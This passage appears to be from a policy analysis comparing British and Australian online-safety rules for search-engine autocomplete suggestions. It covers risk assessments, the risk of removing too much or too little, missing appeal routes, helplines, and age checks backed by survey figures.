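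The Act has no separate rule for search suggestions, so its duties don't depend on where a suggestion appears. TikTok must consider its search bar if suggestions there create a serious risk to children, and Google must consider both its completions and AI Mode.

The weakness is that each company first judges for itself which risks matter and how much detail to give. Regulators would learn very little from a statement that a search engine filters harmful predictions. A useful assessment would give the share of suggestions that reviewers found harmful, with separate figures for completions, related searches and AI follow-ups. It would also describe how the company chose which suggestions to review.

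### Too much removal or too little

People who worry about over-removal have a stronger case against the Australian measures than the British ones. The British measure F1 applies only after a report and only when there is a clear and material risk. The Australian code requires search engines to prevent "violent" predictions without defining the word, and makes no exception for health or education. A cautious company could suppress "domestic violence help" along with descriptions of attacks. Google's rules allow medical and sex-education terms, and the Australian code would be better with a similar exception.

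The British code also has no appeals process for suppressed suggestions. People can appeal only if a search engine removes their content from its results or moves it down, so a drugs charity could not appeal if Google stopped suggesting its name. Losing a suggestion matters less than losing a search result, but companies should still check a sample of the suggestions they remove, especially those about health and support services.

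Britain and Australia both require search engines to show a helpline when somebody searches for suicide methods, but only in the results. A person who types half of such a query and stops wouldn't see it. Regulators could ask search engines to put help among the suggestions as well.

Other critics think the British rules are too weak. The children's rights group 5Rights Foundation argued in *Ofcom* (2023), its response to the draft illegal content code, that the proposals as a whole "fall far short" of what the Act had promised. OSA Network's *Volume 2 vs. Volume 4 analysis* objected that even the draft measures unrelated to takedowns dealt with particular illegal content rather than the design of the service. F1, for example, corrects individual suggestions but doesn't change the system that produces them.

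Ofcom answered similar criticism of its rules on content moderation for services like TikTok. The company Logically wanted more detailed requirements, while the trade body techUK thought the draft was already too prescriptive. Ofcom kept its flexible approach, saying it didn't have enough evidence to specify every detail and that strict rules could have unforeseen consequences.

That answer is reasonable for moderation in general, where services differ greatly, but less convincing for completions in large search engines, because Google already filters completions before showing them and Australia already requires prevention. Ofcom could require a preventive filter without specifying how it should work. It plans to consult in spring 2027 on technology that detects a wider range of harms, and that consultation would be a good time to propose such a requirement.

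### Age checks

The Australian code also requires search engines to check the ages of logged-in users where feasible, and to filter pornography and high-impact violence from the results of those who are probably children. These requirements have been more controversial than the autocomplete measures, and a Senate committee held an inquiry into the code in 2025.

eSafety's submission to that inquiry includes a survey of Australians aged 16 to 18 that supports both sides. Most of them (59%) thought pornography sites should use age checks, but only 33% thought search engines should. When asked about age checks for pornography, 63% were concerned about privacy and data security, and 58% thought people could lie or get around the checks.

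The code partly addresses the privacy concern by not requiring age checks for people who search without logging in. This also lets children avoid the checks by logging out. The search engine must still blur pornographic and violent images by default for logged-out users, but it doesn't have to filter them out.

The autocomplete measures avoid this problem because they apply to everyone. A child who logs out should get the same protection from sexual and violent predictions as one who stays logged in, and the search engine can provide it without determining anyone's age.

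In the same survey, 40% first encountered pornography while searching for something else, visiting a gaming site or checking a social media feed, which offers some support for preventing accidental exposure. But that figure combines three different situations and doesn't show how often a search suggestion was responsible. eSafety could ask about suggestions separately in its next survey, which would give a rough idea of how much the autocomplete measures can achieve.
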